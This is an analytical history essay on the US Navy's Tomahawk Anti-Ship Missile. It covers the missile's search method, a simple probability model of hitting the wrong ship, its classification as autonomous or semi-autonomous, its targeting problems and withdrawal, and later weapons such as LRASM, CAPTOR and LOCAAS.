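Locke modelled the search on the American scout bombers at the Battle of Midway, and in 1975 the Applied Physics Laboratory turned the idea into flight patterns. In the best-known search of that battle, on the morning of 4 June 1942, dive bombers from the carrier *Enterprise* reached the point where their leader expected to meet the Japanese carriers and found empty sea, because the carriers had changed course. He flew on, turned to search, and noticed a single destroyer steaming fast. He guessed that it was rejoining its fleet, followed its heading, and found the carriers.

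A missile could follow the same kind of search pattern, flying to a predicted position and then along a set path through the surrounding sea. But it could not reason about the destroyer as the leader did, and a TASM in his place might well have attacked the ship. The pilots could also see what they were about to bomb.

The laboratory also produced the first manual for using the missile. According to Hatch and colleagues, Joseph Schissler wrote it to support the navy's targeting exercises. It set out the search patterns for the first time and described the targeting problem in terms of the accuracy of sensor reports, their timeliness, and the missile's navigation.

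The first anti-ship Tomahawk flew in December 1976. It travelled 175 nautical miles toward the target, then another 173 in a search pattern before it found the target, which was 240 nautical miles from the launch point. Holland calls this the first flight by a long-range anti-ship cruise missile without any link to a controller. The launching ship planned the whole mission, whereas early land-attack Tomahawks relied on plans made elsewhere.

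If the outward leg pointed straight at the target, the search began 65 miles short of it, and the missile then flew more than two and a half miles for each mile it got closer to the target. At 475 knots, the search would have lasted about 22 minutes. The flight showed that a missile could find a ship this way after flying a long distance on its own. However, it was a single success, and finding a ship is easier than finding a particular ship among others.

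The 1976 test also helps to explain why published ranges disagree. Kopp places the TASM in the 250-nautical-mile class, and *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* also gives 250. Holland gives more than 300. Naval Gazing says the missile could fly 450 but had an effective range of about 250 once it had kept enough fuel to search. A large gap between these two kinds of range is plausible, because the missile in the test flew 348 miles to reach a target 240 miles away. Holland's figure fits neither exactly and may describe what the new engine made possible before any allowance for the search. The best-supported figure for the distance at which a crew could expect to attack a ship is 250.

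### The area of uncertainty

The area of uncertainty is the area in which the target may lie when the weapon arrives. Its size follows from three facts about any report of a ship's position. The report has some error. It is already some minutes old when the missile leaves, and this age is the time-late. The ship also keeps moving while the missile is in the air. If the crew do not know which way the ship will go, it could be anywhere in a circle with the radius

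radius = position error + target speed × (time-late + flight time)

and the area is π times the square of the radius. Work describes the TASM's search as covering the distance the ship could have moved at top speed since launch. That covers the flight time but omits the time-late, which can matter as much.

Suppose the missile flies 250 nautical miles at 475 knots toward a ship that can make 30 knots, and the reported position may be off by 5 miles. The flight takes 250 ÷ 475 = 0.526 hours, or about 32 minutes. If the crew fire as soon as the report is made, the radius is 5 + 30 × 0.526, or about 21 miles, and the area is about 1,360 square nautical miles. If the report is 30 minutes old at launch, a delay the navy's targeting network could easily produce, the radius is 5 + 30 × 1.026, or about 36 miles, and the area is about 4,020 square nautical miles, almost three times as large.

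Other ships ("bystanders") may be in the same circle. We assume that they are scattered at random, averaging one per 1,000 square nautical miles. We also assume that the missile attacks the first ship its seeker finds, and that every ship in the circle is equally likely to be found first. With *k* bystanders in the circle, the chance that the missile attacks the intended ship is 1/(*k* + 1).

The crew cannot know *k*, only the expected number, *n*, which is the area multiplied by the density. For ships scattered at random, the probability of exactly *k* bystanders is *e*^−*n* × *n*^*k* ÷ *k*!, known as the Poisson distribution. Multiplying the chance for each *k* by the probability of that *k*, and adding up the results, gives

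chance of attacking the intended ship = (1 − *e*^−*n*) ÷ *n*

With no delay, *n* is 1.36 and the chance is about 55 percent. With a 30-minute delay, *n* is 4.02 and the chance falls to about 24 percent. The table also includes a shot at Harpoon's range and a TASM shot based on an hour-old report, with all other assumptions unchanged.

| Distance to target and age of report | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Expected bystanders | Chance of attacking the intended ship |
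|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 nautical miles, new | 9 | 240 | 0.2 | 89% |
| 250 nautical miles, new | 21 | 1,360 | 1.4 | 55% |
| 250 nautical miles, 30 minutes old | 36 | 4,020 | 4.0 | 24% |
| 250 nautical miles, 60 minutes old | 51 | 8,100 | 8.1 | 12% |

Every row assumes the same seeker, so in this model Harpoon is no better than the TASM at recognising its target, but it arrives before the target can mix with other ships. Reducing the delay would have helped more than reducing the position error. Starting from the 30-minute case, halving the delay raises the chance from 24 to 37 percent, while halving the position error raises it to 28 percent.

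### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's assumptions make the missile look worse than it was. The circle allows for a ship that runs at 30 knots in any direction, but most ships hold a steady course for long periods, often at lower speeds. If the launching crew knew the target's course and speed, they could aim at its predicted position, and the target would probably be near the middle of the search area. The passive receiver, when it worked, helped the missile select the intended ship. Naval Gazing notes that crews could plan the flight to keep known merchant ships out of the seeker's view.

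Other assumptions are too generous. The formula assumes that the missile finds a ship, but it could run out of fuel first. The 1976 search was 173 miles long. To cover 4,020 square nautical miles in that distance, a missile would have to inspect a strip 23 miles wide without covering the same water twice. The circle also grows during the search, because a 30-knot ship adds another 11 miles to the radius in 22 minutes. The missile's navigation error enlarges the area further, though probably by much less. The model also leaves out decoys, jamming, and guns and missiles that might shoot the TASM down.

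The least realistic assumption is that ships are scattered at random. Merchant ships follow lanes and gather near ports, so the same delay could be harmless in one stretch of ocean and very dangerous in another. Warships usually sail in groups, so a missile that misses its intended ship may hit another enemy ship.

Naval Gazing describes a simulation from the 1980s in which this happened often. Of 139 missiles, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships, which leaves 61 that hit nothing. Of the missiles that hit a ship, 22 percent hit the intended one and 10 percent hit a neutral. The 22 percent is close to the 24 percent in the table only by coincidence, because most of the wrong ships in the simulation were enemies. The blog credits most of its account of the targeting systems to the naval historian Norman Friedman but does not name the original study, so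 these numbers are only a rough guide.

The percentages in the table are therefore illustrations, not estimates of how the TASM would have performed in war. It is more certain that the radius grows in proportion to the time since the report, and that the area grows faster. Unless the crew know where the target is heading or the seeker can recognise it, a longer delay means more ships that the missile could attack by mistake.

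### Who selected the ship?

The navy withdrew the TASM about two decades before the Pentagon first defined autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so no one had to classify it under those definitions. Classifying it now requires deciding whether the human's choice of a ship matters more than the missile's ability to attack a different one.

Work classifies the TASM as autonomous and places it among what he calls bounded search weapons, which patrol a set area for imprecisely located groups or classes of targets. Yet in the same passage he writes that crews fired it "at an enemy ship", using a bearing and an estimated range. This fits badly with his own rule that a weapon is semi-autonomous if the target is chosen before activation. A crew who received a report of a Soviet cruiser, decided to attack it and then launched a TASM had chosen the target before activating the missile.

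The Pentagon's test of intended use suggests that the TASM was semi-autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists homing munitions that lock on after launch, as the TASM did, among the examples of semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's directive also covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", and it applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so that capability does not automatically make a munition autonomous. Work wrote in 2021, before the current version, but the comparison is still fair because the core of the directive did not change, according to the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

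The department's condition for missiles that lock on after launch is that crews do what they can to keep other objects out of the seeker's view. It sets no minimum chance of success. A crew could choose the best bearing and search pattern, use the newest report, and still have only a one-in-four chance of hitting the right ship. Three imagined firings of the same missile show how much the lack of a minimum matters.

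Suppose a crew has a report of one enemy warship and good reason to think that no other ship is within a hundred miles. The missile will attack the first ship it finds, which should be the one the crew chose. The crew has selected the target in every useful sense, and the missile searches only because the ship may have moved. The missile is therefore semi-autonomous under both the directive and Work's rule about the order of events. This depends on the crew being right that no other ship is nearby. The navy's surveillance satellites located ships by their electronic signals, so they could miss a vessel that was not transmitting.

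Now suppose the crew fire the same missile at the same warship in a shipping lane, where there is one other ship for every 100 square nautical miles. Even with a new report, the model gives about 14 bystanders and a 7 percent chance that the first ship the missile meets is the right one. The chance may be much better if the passive receiver picks up the warship's radar, but if the warship is silent, the outcome depends mainly on which vessel lies first along the search path. The directive's test of intention would still make the missile semi-autonomous, provided that the crew had done their best. That seems wrong, because the crew's choice of target has almost no influence on which ship the missile attacks.

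The TASM's seeker would guide it into the wrong ship as accurately as into the right one, so its mistakes were in selecting a target rather than in aiming. Guns miss too, but a shell that misses usually falls in the sea, and nobody calls it autonomous if it lands on the wrong ship.

Suppose the crew have no reported target but send the missile down a strait because they expect enemy ships to pass through it. No human has selected a ship or a specific group of ships, so the missile is autonomous under both the directive and Work's rule. A weapon that can search for 20 minutes has a reasonable chance of finding something in a busy strait, so Scharre and Horowitz's point that a pilot's blind shot would almost certainly be wasted is weaker here. There is no sign that the navy planned to use the TASM in this way, and the missile's control system worked from reports of actual ships. This restraint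 came from the navy's procedures, because the missile would have searched in the same way without a reported target.

Work's label is easiest to defend as a description of what the missile could do, which is also the criterion in the UN text. The semi-autonomous label describes how the navy meant to use the missile. Both labels can be accurate because the directive defines one category by what a weapon can do and the other by its intended use.

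The number of correct hits also depends on how the target is defined, since the directive would let a crew select a whole flotilla instead of a single ship. In the simulation, 17 of the 139 missiles (12 percent) hit the intended ship. If all the other enemy ships had belonged to the same flotilla and the crews had selected it as the target, 70 missiles (50 percent) would have counted as correct hits, with no change to the missile or its flight. Selecting a flotilla is legitimate when every ship in it is an enemy warship. The eight hits on neutral ships would still be errors.

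The probability of success that the ship's control system calculated before launch would have been more useful than either label to a captain deciding whether to fire, as long as it counted a hit on the wrong ship as a failure. A captain with a new report and no other ships near the target could be fairly sure which ship the missile would attack. If the report was an hour old and there were eight other ships in the area, he would have been choosing only a patch of ocean, and the search pattern would largely have determined which ship the missile attacked.

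## Why the Tomahawk anti-ship missile was never used in combat

The US Navy put the TASM on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. It withdrew the missile in 1994, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*, and never fired one at an enemy ship. The first Tomahawks used in combat were land-attack missiles, which American warships launched at Iraq on 17 January 1991.

The navy did attack enemy ships in this period, but with other weapons. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, lists the engagements. American forces fired six Harpoons in a clash with Libya in March 1986. In 1988 they sank an Iranian frigate with Harpoons and an Iranian patrol boat with Standard missiles, an anti-aircraft weapon that can also hit ships. In 1991 carrier aircraft with precision-guided weapons carried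 out most of the attacks on Iraq's navy. These opponents had small fleets that stayed near their own coasts, and American ships and aircraft could usually get close enough to find them without help, so they did not need a missile that could fly 250 nautical miles.

The TASM was meant for a war against the Soviet fleet, and that war never came, which is probably enough to explain why the navy never fired it in combat. The navy's decision to give up the missile while keeping the shorter-range Harpoon needs another explanation.

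### Outlaw Shark

A crew could use the TASM's full range only if someone else told them where the target was. The navy had first tried to send satellite intelligence to a ship in 1972, in a project called Outlaw Hawk. Hess and Holland recount in *Before and After Outlaw Shark* that some messages never arrived and that security rules restricted many others to intelligence staff. The reports that got through came in unfamiliar formats, so the aircraft carrier's crew struggled to match them with what their own sensors showed. They also came too late to be useful except for studying the exercise afterwards.

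In Outlaw Shark, the experiment that followed, satellites picked up radar and radio signals from ships, and ground stations worked out each ship's position, course and speed. Intelligence centres on shore combined these with reports from patrol aircraft, underwater listening arrays and radio direction-finders. A computer at the submarine headquarters in Naples condensed the data and relayed it to a submarine, where a second computer compared it with the submarine's own position and contacts and prepared search patterns for the missile. At first the crew had to type the target's position and movement into the fire-control system by hand.

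Fast delivery depended on a new radio link. Submarines had been receiving messages from a broadcast that usually went out every two hours. With a communications satellite, a submarine could ask for its messages and have them within seconds, so it also exposed its antenna only briefly.

According to Holland, Pentagon budget managers refused to pay for research into over-the-horizon targeting, so a navy communications office funded the experiment, and the cruise missile project later added $700,000. In 1976 Congress gave the navy one year to produce a plan for targeting the TASM, or risk losing all the missile's funding. Within the navy, aviators feared that satellite data would weaken the case for patrol aircraft, while submarine and surface officers worried that they would have to pay for a large command system. Some officers expected the government to divert the satellites to other purposes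 in a crisis, just when the fleet needed them.

In the original exercise, the submarine received data as little as six minutes after a satellite or other sensor had detected the ship. But Hess and Holland write that in exercises through the 1970s and early 1980s, delivery typically took 20 minutes or more, and that new reports on each contact came only once or at most twice an hour.

If a new report comes every half hour and takes 20 minutes to arrive, the latest one on board is between 20 and 50 minutes old, or 35 on average. With hourly reports, the average is 50 minutes. In the previous section's model, a TASM fired from 250 nautical miles away on a six-minute-old report has a 47 percent chance of attacking the intended ship. The chance falls to about 21 percent with a 35-minute-old report and 15 percent with a 50-minute-old one.

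Infrequent reports also made it hard to tell ships apart. If two ships are 10 miles apart and each can make 20 knots, either could reach the other's old position in half an hour, so a new pair of reports might not show which ship is which. The navy tried to solve this by recording small differences between individual radars of the same type, which let analysts match a signal to a particular ship. The method worked only on ships that were transmitting and whose radars had already been recorded.

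Many other ships did not appear in the reports at all. Hess and Holland say that the sensors missed some of the vessels near the target that might attract the missile. This was in one way worse than the delay, because a captain who knows that a report is old can wait for a better one, but he cannot allow for a ship he doesn't know about. The missing ships would also have made any probability of success calculated by the ship's computer too high.

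The navy largely fixed these problems later in the decade. An improved satellite system and a new radio broadcast reported all surface contacts, whether friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, directly to ships and submarines. Reports arrived within seconds, and often enough for crews to follow ships with confidence. By 1987 the fleet was using the broadcast to track its own forces. Equipping the fleet took longer, because the navy wanted receivers on more than 300 ships, submarines and aircraft. The receiver took ten years to go from first idea to full deployment.

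Even instant reports would not have made the TASM reliable in crowded water, because the missile could not receive updates during its half-hour flight. In the same model, a report with no delay gives only a 55 percent chance. The new system helped mainly by letting a captain see the neutral ships near his target and decide not to fire.

### The audit of 1981

The US General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, published *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* in February 1981. The navy was due to decide ten months later whether to produce the submarine version of the TASM, and the auditors thought it had several basic questions to settle first.

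One doubt was whether crews could aim the missile. The navy's evaluations of its tests and exercises from 1978 showed that its ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon was "seriously limited". Every part of the system had weaknesses, and the worst were in identifying ships and assessing damage after an attack. A captain who cannot see the result of an attack does not know whether to fire again or whether he has hit a neutral ship. Ships and submarines also lacked the equipment to target ships over the horizon on their own, so they depended on remote sensors or on aircraft that were scarce and had other duties.

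GAO also criticised the tests, which had no specific criteria for success, took place in a structured setting, and gave results that depended heavily on the scenario. The auditors wanted the navy to test its targeting in the situations where it was most likely to use the missiles, including crises. In a crisis short of war, neutral merchant ships would probably still be sailing normally.

GAO also found that nobody had ever officially approved a mission need for the TASM, and it considered the threat "relatively low". Both findings are surprising given the alarm over Soviet missile ships ten years earlier. One likely reason is that the navy expected its carrier aircraft to sink enemy ships. CIMSEC's *The Politics of Naval Innovation* describes how early supporters of cruise missiles struggled to find a champion among the navy's aviators, submariners and surface officers, because carrier aviation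 was central to the navy's plans for war at sea.

The TASM was also expensive. GAO put its cost at about $4.4 million a missile, compared with about $886,000 for Harpoon, a ratio of about five to one. These were programme costs, which normally spread the cost of development over all the missiles bought, so each cut in the order raised the cost of each remaining missile. The navy had already made large cuts, while also working on tactics that used more missiles by firing several at once.

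Naval Gazing describes a 1980s simulation in which only about one missile in eight hit the intended ship. At GAO's prices, each such hit would have cost very roughly $36 million. The simulation also had about one hit on a neutral ship for every two on the intended target, so firing in salvoes would have meant more hits on neutral ships.

GAO asked the navy to define the TASM's mission, set criteria for the targeting tests, and work out whether the smaller number of missiles would be enough, but it did not recommend cancelling the missile. Some navy officials told the auditors that they expected to demonstrate acceptable targeting for submarines by December 1981. GAO now lists its recommendations as closed but does not describe what the navy did about them. The programme continued after the audit, and the destroyer *Merrill* received the first Tomahawks in October 1982.

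The auditors' criticism of the targeting holds up well. Hess and Holland reach the same conclusion about the early 1980s, even though they plainly admire Outlaw Shark and Hess had held several posts in the development of over-the-horizon targeting.

### When missiles hit the wrong ship

Captains had good reason to worry about bystanders, because anti-ship missiles had already hit ships that nobody had aimed at. In his thesis, Schulte collected every anti-ship missile attack from 1967 to 1992 that he could document, and sorted the targets by whether they could defend themselves and whether they did. The thesis was restricted to official users until 2009, but the Center for Maritime Strategy calls it one of the most significant sources for the work of Wayne Hughes, a theorist of naval missile combat.

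| Target | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate from 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship with no defences, usually a merchant ship | 57.5 of 63 | 91% | 98% |
| Ship with defences that it did not use | 26 of 38 | 68% | 63% |
| Ship that defended itself | 32 of 121 | 26% | 45% |

The half hit counts a near miss that sank a wooden fishing boat. In the first row, 53 of the 63 missiles were Exocets fired in the Iran–Iraq War, and reports up to 1984 credited them with 52 hits.

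The rates measure how often a missile hit something, not how often it hit the ship its crew had chosen. When Israeli missiles fired at Syrian warships hit merchant ships instead, Schulte counted them both as misses in the bottom row and as hits in the top row. He did the same with two Argentine missiles that missed a frigate and hit another ship. A missile that hit the wrong ship therefore raised the hit rate for one kind of target and lowered it for another.

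Outside the Iran–Iraq War, Schulte records 63.5 hits. Seven of them, about one in nine, seem to have been on ships other than the intended target. The sample is small, and the seven come from only four engagements. But most of the crews in these wars fired at fairly short range, often at ships their own sensors had found. A TASM crew firing at a ship 250 miles away would have had much less information about its target.

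The earliest of the four took place off Karachi on the night of 8 December 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, when an Indian missile boat went to attack targets on shore. Schulte writes that it fired two Styx missiles, a Soviet type, and that one hit an oil storage tank and the other sank a British merchant ship. The Styx's simple radar seeker homed on strong echoes. Large ships and steel tanks both return strong echoes, so the seeker may have locked on to the ship because it was the first big object in view.

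This is a guess, since Schulte gives only the outcome. The attack is well established, but according to other accounts the boat fired four missiles and damaged or sank several ships, including a Panamanian tanker. The crew may also have regarded any ship in an enemy port as an acceptable target. Karachi is therefore weak evidence of seeker error, though it does show what happens when crews fire such missiles into a busy anchorage.

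Latakia, a Syrian port, is a clearer case. On the night of 10 October 1973, Syrian missile boats sheltered from an Israeli force behind merchant ships, coming out only to fire. The Israelis fired eight Gabriel missiles, of which three hit missile boats and two hit merchant ships. The following night, off Tartus, two more Gabriels hit and sank a Soviet merchant ship. Kraska's *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea*, citing a manual on the law of naval warfare, also reports that the Israelis sank two merchant ships in the Latakia anchorage.

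The sinkings are thus fairly certain, but neither author explains how the missiles came to hit the merchant ships. According to standard descriptions, the early Gabriel homed on the echo of a radar beam that the launching boat kept pointed at the target. If a missile boat and a much larger merchant ship were both in the beam, the missile could home on the merchant ship's stronger echo instead. If so, having a person control the beam was not enough to prevent the mistake.

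Kraska uses Latakia to explain the legal duties of a naval commander. He argues that commanders at sea must take "reasonable" precautions to spare civilians, a looser standard than the "feasible" precautions the law requires on land. The San Remo Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, applies the stricter standard at sea too. Under either standard, a commander must consider neutral ships near the target. One of Kraska's examples of a reasonable precaution is to postpone or abort an attack when neutral vessels unexpectedly enter the area. A TASM crew could postpone a launch but could not abort the attack once the missile was fired.

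The best-known case is the loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that Britain was using to carry aircraft in the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine jets each fired an Exocet at the British fleet. Schulte writes that their target was the frigate HMS *Ambuscade*, which launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that returns a strong radar echo. The missiles steered into the chaff and flew out the other side with their radars still searching. They then locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor* and hit it, killing 12 people.

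Many details remain uncertain. Schulte and RNA Norwich's *On This Day* both say that two missiles hit, though *On This Day* notes disagreement over whether the warheads exploded on impact or inside the hull. Battle Updates says that only one hit, but most of its account seems to date from before the ship sank. The enthusiast page *Atlantic Conveyor* identifies the aircraft carrier *Hermes*, not the frigate, as the ship the missiles might otherwise have hit. Schulte's dates are also slightly off, since he says the ship sank six days after the attack, but a minister told Parliament that it sank on 29 May (Hansard, 1982).

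The official inquiry might settle what the missiles did. The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict* lists the inquiry's submission as open to readers in London, but the National Archives keeps at least some witness statements closed. It is plausible that chaff diverted the missiles, and this fits how such seekers work, but there is less evidence for their exact path than the story's fame suggests.

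The mistake helped Argentina, because the ship sank with nine helicopters and a large stock of supplies. The same behaviour near neutral shipping would be a disaster. Chaff protects the ship that launches it, but the missile can still hit another ship, and the TASM was designed to keep searching for a long time.

A crew can also choose the wrong ship before launch. In 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistook the American frigate USS *Stark* for an Iranian warship and fired two Exocets. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The missiles had flown to the ship the pilot chose, so a better seeker would not necessarily have helped. A TASM crew acting on a mistaken report could also have attacked the wrong ship, without ever seeing it.

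### Why the navy withdrew it

Neither Hess and Holland nor the U.S. Naval Institute quotes an official reason for the withdrawal. Possible explanations are that the fleet could not aim the missile, that commanders did not trust it, and that the Soviet surface fleet disappeared.

Poor targeting is the best-documented explanation. The U.S. Naval Institute (2016) attributes the TASM's relatively short life to the fleet's inability at the time to identify and target ships several hundred miles away. It adds that a fast ship could move a long way while such a slow missile was in the air. GAO's audit and the history by Hess and Holland support this explanation for the early 1980s. But the navy withdrew the TASM in 1994, several years after satellites began to deliver reports within seconds. If poor targeting had been the only problem, one would expect the navy to have dropped the missile in 1982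 instead.

The end of the Soviet threat fits the date much better. Hess and Holland write that by the time the navy had installed all of its new receivers, the Soviets had greatly reduced their surface deployments on distant seas and the navy had converted most of the missiles for land attack. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Naval Gazing says that the navy still saw no surface threat in 2000, when it began to build destroyers without Harpoon launchers.

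The missiles were also more useful if converted to attack targets on land. The navy launched 297 land-attack Tomahawks in the 1991 Gulf War, and presidents soon wanted more. An unused TASM already had most of the parts of a land-attack missile. Naval Gazing says that many TASMs became Block III land-attack missiles, whereas Seaforces Online says Block IV. Block III is more likely, because it was first used in combat in 1995, while Block IV was still being developed around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

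The evidence that the navy distrusted the missile is much weaker and comes mainly from an exchange in the comments on Naval Gazing. A reader asked whether the navy had doubted that a missile would go for the enemy "rather than the nearest Danish cargo ship", and the author answered "Pretty much, yes." They were discussing Harpoon, not the TASM, and the author cited no officer or document. The navy also kept Harpoon, which had nearly the same seeker, on its older ships after 1994. Officers may well have distrusted the TASM more because it flew so much further, but that distrust would then be a result of the targeting problem, not a separate reason.

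Most likely, poor targeting kept the TASM from becoming very useful, and the collapse of the Soviet fleet then removed the reason to keep improving it. The success of the land-attack version made the decision to withdraw the TASM easy. Distrust of the missile probably played some part, but nobody has shown that a commander refused to fire one, or that the navy withdrew it because of what had happened to merchant ships elsewhere.

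### The mission returns

For more than twenty years after 1994, the navy's main anti-ship missile was Harpoon, with a range of 67 nautical miles. The growth of China's navy revived interest in longer ranges. The Marines, for example, want an anti-ship Tomahawk that they can fire from land. In *Marines want to use Tomahawks to sink enemy ships* (Schogol, 2023), the analyst Stacie Pettyjohn explains that the missile could reach parts of the Taiwan Strait from Japan's southern islands.

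At these distances, a missile needs updates on its target's position during flight. A Tomahawk with a range of 1,000 miles, or about 870 nautical miles, would take about an hour and 50 minutes to fly that far at the TASM's speed. A 30-knot ship could travel 55 nautical miles in that time. The designers of the two new American missiles have tried to solve this with a radio link that can correct the missile's course and seekers that are better at recognising ships.

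Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) has been in service since 2018, when the US Air Force declared it operational on the B-1 bomber. The US Navy followed with its F/A-18 fighters in 2019, and Australia's air force declared it operational in September 2026. The missile has a data link, a receiver for radar signals and an infrared camera, so it can compare a ship's shape with that of its intended target even if the ship's radar is off. In its first flight test, in 2013, it picked out a moving ship from three vessels in the area and hit it.

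Lockheed's website once used the word "autonomous" three times in describing the missile, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*. After a critical *New York Times* article in November 2014, the company changed the word to "semiautonomous" in several places, and later removed both words. The website then said the missile could find a "predefined target" among many ships even when jamming had cut off its communications.

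Scharre uses a company video to work out whether the LRASM anti-ship missile chooses its own target. In the video, a satellite locates a group of enemy ships, and a sailor launches two missiles at a cruiser in the group. The missiles receive updates until jamming breaks the link, then follow planned waypoints and steer around unexpected defences. Near the target, one missile's sensors detect five objects. The missile narrows these to three, compares them with the description of the cruiser, and attacks the one that matches. Scharre concludes that LRASM does not choose its own target, because people chose the cruiser before launch and the missile only confirms which ship it is.

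That conclusion is reasonable if recognition works as well as it does in the video. But a crew could also have launched a TASM at a particular cruiser that a satellite had found, and Work still calls the TASM autonomous. The two missiles differ mostly in how reliably each can find the ship it was sent to attack. A company's animation cannot show how reliable a missile is, and finding the right ship in a test with three ships on a range is much easier than finding it in a shipping lane with decoys.

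The Maritime Strike Tomahawk is less advanced. Raytheon is adding an anti-ship seeker to the Block V Tomahawk, a land-attack missile that already has a two-way satellite link. Operators can use the link to send the missile a new target or position in flight, which no TASM crew could do. If the link works, the age of the report at launch matters much less than the age of the last update.

There is little public evidence on how well the new seeker recognises ships. *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)*, the fiscal 2023 review by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gave 2025 as the navy's target for putting the missile into service but had no data on its performance against ships. A year later, DOT&E reported that the navy had carried out no operational tests of the missile during fiscal 2024 and had still not settled its requirements. The fuze seemed to work as designed,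 but DOT&E otherwise had too little data to judge whether the missile was effective, and it asked the navy for a test plan. GAO made a similar complaint in 1981, when it said the navy was approaching a production decision without clear criteria for success.

It is unclear whether the missile has since entered service. In an April 2026 interview for Military Times' *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles*, the analyst Mark Cancian still described the Tomahawk as a "ground attack missile" and Block V as the current version, though he was discussing a campaign against land targets. CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury* reports that the navy had by then fired more than 850 Tomahawks in the first four weeks of that campaign, at about $3.6 million each. Because the anti-ship version is a modified Block V, each missile fired at land targets leaves the navy with one fewer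 to convert for use against ships.

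## Limits on where, when and what a weapon may attack

A TASM crew chose a bearing and a search pattern, but after launch they could not control which ship the missile found. Designers of other weapons also wanted to hit targets that nobody could see at the moment of firing, and they looked for ways to avoid hitting anything else. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine stayed in one place and attacked only submarines. LOCAAS, an American flying munition, carried a library of approved targets and could search only a small area for a short time. The first Soviet long-range anti-ship missiles sent a radar picture back to the launching vessel, where a person chose which ship to attack.

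### A mine that waited for submarines

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", entered service in 1979. Aircraft or submarines could lay it in deep water, where an anchor held it in place. The capsule contained a Mark 46, a small homing torpedo that the navy's aircraft and ships also used.

According to Work, the mine's upward-looking sonar ignored surface ships and listened for a particular type of acoustic signature. This works well in deep water, because sound from vessels nearer the surface reaches a deep hydrophone by a nearly direct route that changes little with the weather. A small computer compared the sound with the signatures of ships and submarines. If the sound matched a submarine's, the mine released the torpedo, which searched in a circle or along a snaking path and homed on the target. Wikipedia's *Mark 60 CAPTOR* describes the tracking before release as passive, but in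 other accounts the mine switched to active sonar to measure the submarine's distance.

VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 Captor Mine*, a page by veterans of a navy patrol squadron, adds that the torpedo was meant to attack only submerged targets. This limit, much like Fido's depth ceiling, gave surface ships a second layer of protection if the mine misclassified them. It also had the same drawback, since a surfaced Soviet submarine would presumably have been safe from the mine, though easier for aircraft to find.

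Work rates the risk of an unintended engagement as "extremely low". He argues that there were no civilian objects under the sea, that the mine ignored surface ships, and that friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. He is right about civilians, apart from a few research submersibles. But friendly submarines could reliably avoid the minefields only if every allied crew had an up-to-date chart of these secret areas and knew its own position accurately after weeks under water. The navy also had good reason to show that chart to as few people as possible, because a Soviet planner who saw it could route submarines around the mines.

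The VP-4 Association claims that CAPTOR also ignored the signatures of friendly submarines, and Wikipedia says the mine could tell them from hostile ones. If the mine could do this reliably, friendly crews would have had little need to keep away. Work's account is more cautious and probably closer to how the navy would have used the mine.

Work does not mention neutral submarines, whose crews would have had no chart of the minefields. Their acoustic signatures might not have protected them either. India bought Foxtrot-class submarines from the Soviet Union from the late 1960s, and these would have sounded very much like the Soviet navy's own. The danger was probably small in the North Atlantic, where neutral submarines had little reason to go, but larger in the Indian Ocean. The United States never laid CAPTOR in a war, so Work could judge only the design and the plan for using it. His rating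 seems right for civilians but somewhat too confident for neutral submarines.

### LOCAAS and the hunt for missile launchers

A mine is no use against a target that may never pass it, such as a mobile missile launcher. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews drove Scud launchers out of hiding, fired and left within minutes. Coalition aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, probably four times as many as Iraq owned. Watts reports in *Six Decades of Guided Weapons and Battle Networks* (2007), a study for the Washington think tank CSBA, that researchers could not later confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed even one.

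The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was supposed to fly to the area and find the launcher itself. Although Work dates its development to after the war, Warwick reports in FlightGlobal that the research began in 1990, so the Scud hunt probably gave an existing project a more urgent purpose.

*Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, a 1999 page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a munition 30 inches long that weighed 90 to 100 pounds and had a small jet engine. Its seeker was a laser radar, which recorded an object's three-dimensional shape by measuring the distance to many points in a scene. Software compared each shape with a library of approved targets. If one matched, it chose the aim point and how the warhead would detonate: as a long rod against heavy armour, as a slug from further off, or as fragments against soft vehicles.

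The Air Force required the weapon to distinguish targets from non-combatants and one type of target from another. Missile launchers are hard to distinguish because they are large lorries, and Iraq had built some of its own on commercial trailers. A strict match would miss a launcher that was under a camouflage net or wasn't in the target library, while a loose match would accept fuel tankers.

The size of the search area matters as much as the quality of the match. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten lorries in every square mile and the software mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. Over 19 square miles, the expected number of mistakes is 0.19, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^−0.19, or 17 percent. Over 62 square miles, with the same seeker and library, that chance rises to 46 percent.

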